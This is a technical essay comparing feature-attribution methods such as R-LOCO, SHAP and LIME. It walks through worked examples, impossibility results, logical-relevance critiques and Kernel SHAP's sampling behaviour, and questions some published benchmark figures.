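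In the running example, when X6 is below zero, the best prediction without X1 is X2. The squared error is then X1², which averages 1/3, so X1 gets a score of 1/3, and X2 does too for the same reason. Leaving out X3, X4 or X5 adds no error, so they get zero. Without X6, the best prediction is halfway between the two sums, and that squared error also averages 1/3. Rows with a positive X6 have the same pattern with X3 and X4 in place of X1 and X2, so clustering can separate the two groups. Plain LOCO averages over both groups, which makes X1 to X4 equally important everywhere.

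Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely inside one region, R-LOCO's scores for the features that don't define the regions depend only on that region's rule. The score of X6 still depends on X3 and X4, as their derivation of the 1/3 shows. If a cluster contains rows from another region, the error grows with the share of those rows.

They also give a function on which the clustering fails, f(X) = X2 × sgn(X1), where sgn(X1) is 1 when X1 is positive and −1 when it is negative. Leaving out either feature produces a squared error of X2² whatever the sign of X1, so the clustering doesn't separate positive from negative X1. The same two features are active in both cases, however, so R-LOCO would still identify them correctly and lose only the direction of the effect. Adding signed errors to each row's list restores the direction.

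### The experiments

Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on three functions of independent features distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The first is the running example. The second has ten features and outputs X1 + X2² + √|X3| if X10 is at most zero, and X4 + X5² + √|X6| otherwise. The third also has ten features and outputs the sum of two terms. The first term is 3√3·X1X2 if X3 is positive and √3·X4X5 otherwise. The second term is 3·X6X7 if X8 is positive and X9X10 otherwise.

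SHAP and LIME explained the functions directly, and SHAP used the exact explainer from its software library. R-LOCO trained XGBoost models (boosted decision trees) using only the functions' inputs and outputs, so its scores include some fitting error.

Amoukou and Brunel rescaled the absolute scores to add up to 1, then measured the share of locally active features in the top k. Not counting the switching features, k is 2, 3 and 4 for the three functions. The table gives the share found over 50 runs, with the average credit given to an unimportant feature in brackets. The false-positive share is always one minus the share found, because an inactive feature replaces every active one that drops out of the top k.

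| Method | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.03) |
| R-LOCO with the true regions supplied | 1.00 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.03) | 0.94 (0.04) |
| R-LOCO with tree-based clusters | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.04) | 0.50 (0.06) |
| R-LOCO clustering on input values | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.74 (0.04) | 0.65 (0.05) |
| LOCO (global) | 0.50 (0.09) | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.06) |
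| Exact Shapley values | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.08) | 0.44 (0.06) |
| LIME | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.43 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.06) |

R-LOCO performs best by a wide margin on the first two functions. The clustering settings matter little on the first function, where R-LOCO found 96% to 98% of the active features using k-means with 2 to 20 clusters. With the same settings, it found only 57% to 64% on the third function.

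The R-LOCO paper chose these tests, and they suit its method. All three functions have sharp switches that divide the inputs into regions, which is the structure R-LOCO is meant to find. The scoring also counts a feature as important whenever its rule applies, whatever the feature's value. At x, R-LOCO gives X1 and X2 the same score although they add 0.2 and 0.9 to the output. That doesn't hurt its results here, but it would under a measure that compared amounts. SHAP loses a point whenever an active feature is close to its average, even though such a feature does contribute little to the difference from the average prediction.

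Amoukou and Brunel also tested R-LOCO on XGBoost models for two real datasets, on diabetes and California house prices. They replaced the highest-ranked features with zeros and measured how much worse the predictions became. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it was best at choosing the top three features, but a competing regional method did slightly better after that. These deletion tests have the weaknesses described in the first section.

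### Why 0.41 is hard to explain

The reported 0.41 for exact Shapley values on the first function doesn't fit the theory. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. An inactive feature's score is a quarter of its value, so it never exceeds 0.25 in size. An active feature larger than 1/3 in size scores more than that, so it is always in the top two, and this happens two thirds of the time. When the active feature is smaller than 1/3, it drops out of the top two with probability 11/18. The expected share is therefore

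1 − (1/3) × (11/18) = 43/54 ≈ 0.80

which is about twice the reported figure. Unused features such as X5 can't close the gap, since they score zero. If X6 competed for a place in the top two and counted as an error, the share would still be about 0.70.

The reported shares for the other two functions are also surprisingly low. Excluding the switch, the second function has nine features, three of them active, so a random ranking would find a third of the active ones. The reported share is 0.30. For the third function, a random ranking would find half, and the reported share is 0.44. Exact Shapley values should do much better than guessing, because they weight an active feature's effect three times as heavily as an inactive one's in the second function and five times as heavily in the third.

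Nothing in the appendix accounts for the difference. Amoukou and Brunel used held-out rows as background data, which adds a little sampling error but not nearly enough. They have promised to release the code, which would presumably settle the question. Mistakenly ranking all six features by their signed scores, without taking absolute values, would reproduce the number, giving 0.41. This may be a coincidence, because a random ranking of X1 to X5 gives 0.40, and the same mistake would put LIME at about 0.45 instead of 0.53. The paper also describes taking absolute values. Its discussion of the results is also inconsistent with its table, giving a range of 30% to 66% for SHAP and LIME although neither exceeds 53% in the table.

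LIME's 0.53 is easier to believe. As the previous section showed, default binning gives nearly equal coefficients to active and inactive features in the same kind of bin. LIME would find 69% of the active features if it always ordered these pairs correctly, and 50% if sampling error ordered them randomly. Exact SHAP should therefore beat LIME on this function, the opposite of the published order.

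An earlier version of the experiment supports the formula. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Ibrahim Amoukou (2023) used ten features and a function that adds X1 and X2 if X10 is at most zero, and X5 and X6 otherwise. He counted every feature whose score reached a threshold as a discovery, instead of taking the top k. SHAP and LIME found all the active features at every threshold, but 50% of SHAP's discoveries and 60% of LIME's were false. The formula also gives 50% for SHAP if the switch, X10, is left out and zero scores don't count as discoveries, because four features have non-zero scores and two of them are active. So SHAP's error in that test was to credit the inactive pair as well as the active one.

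The thesis results are less favourable to R-LOCO on the function with switched products. It found every active feature, but typically 40% to 60% of the features it selected were inactive, compared with 20% to 40% for SHAP and 0% to 20% for LIME. Ibrahim Amoukou still judged R-LOCO much better overall, because the other two methods missed active features at some thresholds. He also trained a tree with a linear model in each leaf on California house prices, after shuffling every column to make the features independent. R-LOCO was best at finding the features with non-zero slopes in the relevant leaf, followed by SHAP and then LIME.

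### What SHAP's credit to X3 means

Lundberg and Lee describe SHAP scores as explaining how to get from the average prediction to f(x), not as a list of the locally active features. An inactive rule can affect the scores because the average includes rows where the rule applies. Someone who knew only that X3 is 0.8 would correctly expect an output of 0.4, and X3's SHAP score of 0.20 reflects how useful that information is before X6 is known.

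I think this defence works for someone who wants to compare a prediction with the average, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change the prediction. If the output were a credit score, an applicant who saw 0.20 for X3 and 0.15 for X1 might reasonably try to change X3 first, but no change to X3 would affect the score.

Limiting the background data to rows with X6 at or below zero removes the problem. Every coalition then uses the first rule, and the Shapley values at x become 0.2 for X1, 0.9 for X2 and zero for everything else. These values account for the difference between this prediction and others made under the same rule. X6 gets no credit because it is at or below zero both in x and in every background row.

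Several regional methods work on this principle. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that many explanation methods disagree because they treat interactions differently, and presents a method that looks for regions where interactions are weak. R-LOCO was compared with this method on the housing data. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) generalises the approach and adds dependence between features as a second source of disagreement. GADGET, described in a research note from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026), repeatedly splits the data where doing so most reduces the variation in a feature's effect. Plots of SHAP values then reliably summarise the feature's effect within each resulting group.

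All of these methods have to find the regions first. The running example has one boundary, at X6 = 0, and the small decision tree that Amoukou and Brunel trained to describe R-LOCO's clusters made its first split exactly there. The third function has two switches and four combinations of rules. R-LOCO's share on that function fell from 0.94 with the true regions to 0.67 with the regions it found.

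## Formal results on what Shapley values can fail to show

An applicant who sees a score of 0.20 for X3 and decides to change X3 is using SHAP to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, such predictions may be no better than guessing when they are based on the scores at a single input. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a different case against SHAP, using classifiers small enough to check by hand.

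### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background data, which is Shapley's efficiency axiom. "Linear" is narrower here than in Shapley's axioms and means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope for each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the explained input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature.

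The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its value at x and the other features stay fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test between two candidate behaviours, for example "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls". The user sees only the scores at x and applies some rule, possibly a random one, to decide whether to reject the first candidate. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first candidate among all models that behave that way. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models that behave the second way. The theorem states that for any rule

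specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time reaches this limit, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

The theorem requires some of the background data to lie outside the neighbourhood of x, which is nearly always true. It also requires a model class rich enough to include functions that follow either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight pieces of any slope. ReLU neural networks satisfy this because they are built from linear pieces. A random forest's output is made of steps, so it doesn't meet the condition as written, but the same construction should work with steps of any height. Linear models don't meet the condition, and their slopes can be recovered from SHAP scores, because each score equals the slope times the feature's distance from its average.

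### Three models with the same score

The proof keeps the model fixed near x and changes it far from x until the score takes the desired value. The following example, which is not in the paper, does this with a single feature t spread evenly from −1 to 1. The explained point is t = 0.5. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(0.5) minus the average output.

| Model | Output for t below 0 | Output for t from 0 up | Output at 0.5 | Average output | SHAP score | Slope at 0.5 |
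|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | t | t | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Falling | 1 + 3t | 1 − t | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Flat | 0.5 + 2t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A user therefore can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether to raise the feature, lower it or leave it alone. Adding functions of other features to any of these models leaves the score at 0.5, because the method is linear. The score can also change while the behaviour near x stays the same. If the falling model had a slope of 7 instead of 3 below zero, its average output would be −1 and its score 1.5.

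The theorem applies to a user who has the scores for only one input. At t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, the rising model's scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the falling model's are 0.6 and 0.4, so three explanations are enough to tell the models apart. For a model without interactions, plotting a feature's SHAP scores against its values shows the feature's function exactly, up to a constant.

### The average case and the experiments

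Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so a single problematic pair of models is enough to prove the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues note that there are uncountably many such pairs, but this doesn't mean training often produces them.

They therefore also give an average-case result for the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, the score and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of these models. This result depends on x having an average of zero, which the proof assumes but the statement leaves out. If n = 2 and all the background data lie at x = 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. Centred features do satisfy the condition.

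They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets, then explained each network's outputs on 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

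The first task, recourse, was to determine whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it. The second, identifying spurious features, was to determine whether moving the feature changed the output more than 80% of comparable moves did. The decision rule compared a threshold with the score in the first task and with the score's absolute value in the second. Trying 40 thresholds gave a receiver operating characteristic curve for each case.

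SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient-based methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no better than chance on others. On images, no method did much better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues plot the curves but do not report the areas under them, so the differences cannot be stated exactly.

The recourse results show that a common way of reading SHAP fails, but not that the theorem explains the failure. If t averages 0, a linear model with output 2t has a SHAP score of −1 at t = −0.5, although raising t raises the output. Under the decision rule, this negative score means the feature should be lowered. The paper notes that every method recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly, and dividing the score by the feature's difference from its average would give the correct slope. But the rule uses only the score's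 sign, so for a linear model with symmetric features it would be no better than guessing. The recourse curves would therefore be near chance even if the networks were almost linear.

The spurious-feature task doesn't have this problem, because it ignores the sign. A steeper slope gives a larger absolute score on average, so SHAP should beat guessing on a nearly linear model. SHAP's poor results on this task are better evidence that we can learn little about the trained networks' local behaviour from their scores.

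### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. To check whether the output depends on a feature near x, the user can draw random values for that feature within a range of width δ and see whether the output moves. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds L. If the output moves by ε and returns, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 2ε/L wide. With n random values, the chance of hitting that stretch at least once is

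1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never flags a feature that has no effect in the range. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, each draw succeeds 40% of the time, so five draws find the dependence 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply if several features have to move together. For ten features, the chance per draw falls to roughly 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500. This fits the paper's estimate that about 20,000 model evaluations would give a sensitivity above 90%.

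In the running example, the applicant would need only a few queries to avoid wasting effort on X3. For X6, the answer would depend on whether the chosen range extends past the switch.

### Why LIME falls outside the theorem

LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so LIME isn't complete and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for those but leave the proof to future work.

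Their experiments also provide little evidence about LIME as most people run it. The researchers drew 100 samples close to the explained row and used no bins. These settings make their version much more local than the package's default and suit both tasks.

At the default kernel width for one feature, LIME's coefficients for the three one-feature models are 1 for the rising model, −0.29 for the falling model and 0.36 for the flat one. LIME separates the three, but it gives the flat model a slope it doesn't have. Adding one unused column widens the default kernel from 0.75 to 1.06 and changes the falling model's coefficient to +0.15, which has the wrong sign. These figures again come from the package's formulas without bins, ridge penalty or sampling error, with the outer lines extended beyond −1 and 1.

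### A logical definition of relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, claim that SHAP scores necessarily mislead about the relative importance of features. They judge the scores against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their observed values keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would allow the prediction to change. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

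Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, analyze a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. They explain the tree's output of 0 for the input in which all four features are 0.

Holding features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output whatever feature 1 is. If any one of those three is free to change, the output can become 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {2, 3, 4}, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

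For the Shapley values, all 16 possible inputs are equally likely. Each feature has the same chance of being revealed first, second, third or last, so its score is the plain average of the changes at those four positions:

| Features already revealed | Average change from revealing feature 1 | Average change from revealing feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1/12 |
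| 3 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Shapley value | 11/64 ≈ 0.172 | −23/192 ≈ −0.120 |

Features 3 and 4 have the same score as feature 2, so feature 1, which is irrelevant, has the largest score in absolute value. As with X3 in the running example, its credit comes from coalitions that leave other features hidden. Only three of the 16 inputs give an output of 1, and feature 1 is 0 in all of them, so learning that feature 1 is 0 before learning any other feature doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

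Marques-Silva and Huang repeated the calculation for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. Their percentages count a function as a problem if even one of its 16 inputs is. The same table also lists the number of affected inputs, which gives a much lower rate for the more serious problems:

| Problem | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
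| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The worked example is a rare case, and "necessarily" is too strong a word for errors in ranking. The count also weights every possible function equally. Most of these are arbitrary patterns of zeros and ones with strong interactions, so the rates don't apply to trained models.

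### Changing what the coalitions are worth

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, attribute misleading SHAP scores to the coalition values, not the Shapley formula. Their example is a regression tree with two binary features. The tree outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 if feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 if feature 2 is 1. At the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is zero. Revealing it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel. Feature 2 gets 0.25, although it has no effect when feature 1 is 1.

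(They treat outputs that differ by no more than 0.5 as the same. Since 1.5 differs from 1 by exactly 0.5, feature 2 would also be relevant under that definition. The example works with any smaller tolerance.)

Their strictest remedy gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. They prove that a feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, features 2, 3 and 4 would each get 1/3 and feature 1 would get zero. However, these scores are NP-hard to compute for some families of circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed quickly.

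A milder remedy replaces the average output with the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction, which takes only a small change to the SHAP software. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. But this remedy can't fix the four-feature example. When the output is only 0 or 1 and the prediction is 0, that share is one minus the average output. Every score changes sign but keeps its size, so feature 1 still ranks first.

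### Whether relevance is the right standard

Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading when they disagree with logical relevance. Their examples therefore prove that the two standards differ, but they don't show which one a user should prefer. Relevance concerns what guarantees a prediction, while SHAP accounts for how the prediction differs from the average, and for that purpose feature 1's score of 0.172 is correct.

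Létoffé and colleagues reply that adversarial examples, the smallest changes to an input that alter its prediction, also identify the relevant features. This isn't independent support, because minimal sets of features that can change the prediction and minimal sufficient sets always yield the same relevant features. The stronger reply is that advocates of Shapley values invited the comparison. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier paper which states that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Many readers would take this as a stronger guarantee than the dummy axiom provides.

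Relevance does well on the running example. The only minimal set that guarantees an output of exactly 1.1 is {X1, X2, X6}, so the strict scores would be 1/3 for each of these features and zero for X3, X4 and X5. These scores recover both active features and the selector, but they don't show that X2 adds 0.9 and X1 only 0.2. The result also depends on the tolerance. If outputs within 0.35 of each other count as the same, fixing X1 through X4 is also sufficient, because the two rules give 1.1 and 0.8. X3 and X4 then become relevant, although changing either alone still doesn't change the output.

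### What the results imply about data

Liang and colleagues cite both lines of work as showing that methods such as LIME and SHAP fail to identify the signal features of data-generating processes, but neither tests this. Bilodeau and colleagues study how a trained model behaves near an input x. Marques-Silva and Huang start from complete tables of outputs, with no data or training, and their counterexamples don't concern LIME.

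If the fitted model reproduced the data-generating process exactly, the results would apply to the data, but they would be about locally active features. Suppose the four-feature rule were the data-generating process. All four features would be signal features because the rule uses them all, even though feature 1 is irrelevant when every value is 0. A study that scored explanations against the signal features would therefore count feature 1's high score as a success.

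The dummy axiom prevents exact marginal SHAP from crediting a noise feature when the model is correct, and none of these examples shows it doing so. The two-feature regression tree comes closest to a real miss. Feature 1 is part of the rule but scores zero at (1, 1), the same as a noise feature. It scores 0.5 at (1, 0), so averaging absolute scores over many rows would recover it. Computing AUROC separately for each row, as Liang and colleagues do, would show the miss at (1, 1).

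## Interactions, many features and limited sampling

In the two-feature regression tree of the last section, feature 1 scored zero at (1, 1) because its effect depends on feature 2. The simplest interaction of this kind is a product. Let

f(X) = X1 × X2

where X1 and X2 are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The output is 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ. Neither feature helps to predict the output on its own, because f is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of X1.

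### How LIME and SHAP score a product

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0. Revealing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0, and then revealing the other raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half of all orders, so each gets a SHAP score of ½, half the product. At (1, −1) both get −½. Features that f doesn't use get zero, so the absolute scores separate signal features from noise features perfectly in every row.

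LIME gives both features zero if its kernel is so wide that all samples count equally. The average output is then 0 among samples with X1 = 1 and also among those with X1 = −1, so a straight line finds no effect. With a narrower kernel, samples that share the explained row's X2 count more, and among those the output does depend on X1. If the package treats the two features as categories, its default width gives each a coefficient of 0.44. But that width grows with the number of columns, and the coefficient falls to 0.15 with six columns, 0.04 with 20 and 0.009 with 100. (These values leave out the ridge penalty and sampling error.)

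SHAP finds the right features here, but its scores don't show that the effect is joint. The additive function g(X) = (X1 + X2)/2 also outputs 1 at (1, 1), with SHAP scores of ½ and ½. Changing X1 to −1 lowers g to 0 and f to −1. Changing both features to −1 lowers g to −1 but leaves f at 1.

One number per feature isn't enough to tell f from g. For two independent features, any function splits into its average, an effect a₁ of X1 alone, an effect a₂ of X2 alone and a joint effect a₁₂. The SHAP scores are

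φ₁ = a₁ + ½a₁₂ and φ₂ = a₂ + ½a₁₂

which is two equations for three unknowns. Explaining more rows helps. For f, the score of X1 = 1 is ½ in some rows and −½ in others, while for g it is always ½. If a feature's marginal SHAP score varies between rows that share the same value, the feature must interact with something, but the spread doesn't identify the partner.

### Early tests: XOR, orange skin and switch

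*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) included a product of features in an influential set of simulated tests. Each dataset had ten features and a yes-or-no outcome. The features were independent and standard normal, except in the switch test, where X1 came from one of two bell curves centred at 3 and −3. The study trained a neural network on each dataset and explained 10,000 of its predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and the paper's own method, L2X, among others. L2X trains a second network to select the most informative features for each row.

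| Test | Exponent that sets the chance of "yes" | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | X1X2 | SHAP among the best, LIME not |
| Orange skin | X1² + X2² + X3² + X4² − 4 | Both near the optimum, LIME among the most stable |
| Nonlinear additive | −100 sin(2X1) + 2 abs(X2) + X3 + exp(−X4) | Both behind L2X |
| Switch | X1 selects orange skin on X2–X5 or nonlinear additive on X6–X9 | Both behind L2X |

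Chen and colleagues scored each method by the median rank it gave the true features in each row. The best possible score is 1.5 for two true features, 2.5 for four and 3 for five. They show the ranks only as box plots, so the table gives the order of the methods, not exact ranks.

The XOR result agrees with the arithmetic for the product. LIME's stability on orange skin may be due to its default bins. For a standard normal feature with equally weighted samples, the average of X² in any quartile bin differs from its average in the other three by 1.14 in size. LIME would therefore give every signal feature about the same score whatever its value. The exact SHAP score of X² is X² − 1, which is close to zero when X is near 1 or −1, so SHAP can rank a signal feature low in those rows. (Both figures are for the exponent itself, not the probability calculated from it.)

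The median rank is a weak measure for the switch test, because it is still 3, the best possible value, when the four features of the active rule take the first four places and the switch itself comes last. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that L2X can leave out the switch without losing accuracy. L2X trains its selecting network together with a network that predicts from the selected features, and it replaces unselected features with zeros. The predicting network can therefore learn that a zero in the switch column means "above the threshold". The paper still uses closely related XOR, orange-skin and switch tests.

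All these comparisons also depend on the fitted model. Chen and colleagues inferred from error rates that the networks had learned the signal features and ignored the rest, but did not check this separately.

### Two thousand formulas with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, avoided fitting error by applying the explainers directly to 2,000 random formulas. They checked how much credit each feature received as well as how the features ranked. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which were unused, and some formulas included joint effects of two or three features. All features were independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1.

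Each formula is a sum of effects, which are terms that can't be split into a sum of smaller ones. An effect's true contribution is its value at the explained row. For example, if the formula is X1X2 + X3² and the row is (0.5, 0.8, 0.6), the joint effect of X1 and X2 contributes 0.40 and the effect of X3 contributes 0.36.

LIME and SHAP return separate scores for X1 and X2, so neither score can be compared directly with the 0.40. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm solves this by linking each effect to every score that shares a feature with it. Effects and scores connected by these links form one group, and the algorithm compares the group's total score with its total true contribution. In the illustration, it would compare the sum of the scores for X1 and X2 with 0.40, and the score for X3 with 0.36. Adding a term X2X3 to the formula would merge all three features into one group.

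LIME and SHAP scores first need to be in the same units. SHAP scores are relative to the average output, so Carmichael and Scheirer add each group's average contribution back. They multiply LIME's coefficients by the feature values because a coefficient is a slope, not the amount a feature contributes. For the same reason, they object to earlier tests that used a linear model's coefficients as the ground truth.

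Sixteen formulas that produced non-real numbers were discarded. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME 39%. Of the other three methods, partial dependence, which averages the output with one feature fixed, explained 82%. MAPLE, which fits a linear model to neighbours chosen by a tree ensemble, explained 80%, and SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values, explained 40%. MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory.

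LIME failed when its perturbed inputs gave the formula no valid output, for example by requiring the logarithm of a negative number. Binning was off, so LIME drew these inputs from a normal distribution. For a feature spread evenly from −1 to 1, about 8% of the draws fall outside that range. SHAP takes its values from the background data, so it produces invalid inputs less often, but it can still combine values that are invalid together.

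Every explainer's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP's explanations were the closest to the truth. LIME produced explanations for only the simpler of the large formulas, so it seems to improve with more features in some of the plots, and its average errors come from an easier set of formulas than SHAP's.

### Why interactions raise SHAP's error in this test

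The workshop version of the study, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), concludes that all the explainers eventually assign importance incorrectly, especially when features interact. For SHAP, I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that Kernel SHAP's estimates get worse.

Exact marginal Shapley values would have no error in this test, however strong the interactions. The groups share no features, so each formula is a sum of separate functions, one per group. By linearity and the dummy axiom, a feature gets credit only from its own group's function. By efficiency, the scores in a group add up to that function's value minus its average. Adding the average back gives the group's true contribution, provided both averages come from the same background data. SHAP's errors must therefore come from sampling coalitions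 or the background data, which Carmichael and Scheirer condensed to 100 cluster centres.

The same reasoning casts doubt on their illustration of how SHAP fails. For the formula x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, they show SHAP's total diverging exponentially from the truth as one feature approaches zero. All these terms belong to one group, and Kernel SHAP forces its scores to add up to the output minus the average even when it samples coalitions. A wrong average would shift every row by the same amount, so it could not produce a growing gap. The cause is probably a numerical problem or a fault in the implementation.

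Converting LIME's slopes to contributions by multiplying them by the feature values creates a different kind of error. If an effect is exp(X) and X is −0.5, the contribution and the slope are both 0.61, but the slope times the value is −0.30, so an explanation with exactly the right slope would get the wrong sign. For an effect of X1X2, the exact slopes times the values sum to 2X1X2, so a perfectly local fit would overstate the joint effect by a factor of two.

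### SHAP's best results: trained additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models that add up separate effects, so that the true contributions could be read off them. Some were generalised additive models (GAMs), which use smooth curves, and others used small neural networks. They trained the models on Boston house prices, reoffending risk (COMPAS), home-equity loans (FICO) and reduced images of four handwritten digits (MNIST). They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the scores and the true contributions point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

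| Data and model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 |
| Boston, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | 0.781 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| FICO, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.253 |

This is the clearest evidence that SHAP can describe a trained model correctly. On the Boston and COMPAS data, nearly all the effects involved a single feature, so SHAP's individual scores were correct, not just the group totals. On MNIST, every effect involved a pair of pixels, so the result doesn't show how SHAP divided the credit between the two.

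One of the Boston columns is calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP estimated this column's contributions to the network's predictions with a typical error of 0.13 times the interquartile range of the true contributions. LIME's error was 3.04 times that range, and LIME recovered little more than the column's average contribution. An auditor relying on LIME would not have seen how the predicted price changed with the column's value.

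The success applies to the fitted models, because Carmichael and Scheirer did not test whether the models had learned the right effects from the data. The method also can't be extended to most ordinary neural networks. If all the features interact, they form one group, and any explainer whose scores add up to the output gets a perfect result. Carmichael and Scheirer say that their framework can identify poor explainers but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

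### How many coalitions Kernel SHAP needs

Kernel SHAP has to sample coalitions because their number doubles with each added feature. The table assumes 100 background rows, and Kernel SHAP needs a prediction on each row for every coalition.

| Features | Coalitions | Predictions for an exact answer | Share covered by a sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 100,000 | all |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million | 0.2% |
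| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 107 billion | 0.0002% |

Low coverage does no harm if the model is additive, because the regression then fits the coalition values perfectly. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) notes that the regression gives the exact scores once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine them. For 30 features, 29 suitable coalitions are enough.

When features interact, Kernel SHAP's scores depend on which coalitions are sampled. Suppose the model is again the product X1X2, explained at (1, 1), but the data now include a feature X3 that the model doesn't use. The coalitions {X1} and {X2} both have a value of 0. If the sample contains only these two, the regression gives X1 and X2 scores of 0. The three scores must add up to 1, so X3, the noise feature, gets all the credit. The dummy axiom rules out this error for exact SHAP, but not for sampled Kernel SHAP.

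Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, as more coalitions are sampled, the estimates approach a normal distribution around the exact scores, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. They checked this on a game with four features and a nonlinear value function, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The formula for the error was already accurate at 256 samples.

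Paired sampling, which adds the complement of every sampled coalition, is much more efficient. In the example, the complements of {X1} and {X2} are {X2, X3} and {X1, X3}, which also have a value of 0. The regression on all four coalitions gives the exact scores of ½, ½ and 0. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two features, provided the sampled coalitions determine the scores uniquely.

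Mayer and Wüthrich prove the same for a method that samples orders of features instead of coalitions, where a single order and its reverse are enough. For 30 features, this takes 60 coalition values instead of about a billion. They prefer this method to Kernel SHAP because it also recovers additive parts of a model when the paired regression doesn't. For example, a feature that the model never uses doesn't change the output at any position in any order, so its score is zero in every sample.

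Three-way interactions still leave some error. For the product X1X2X3 at (1, 1, 1), the last feature revealed gets all the credit. Averaging one order with its reverse therefore gives two of the features a score of ½ each and the third a score of 0, while the exact scores are ⅓ each. Averaging more pairs of orders corrects this.

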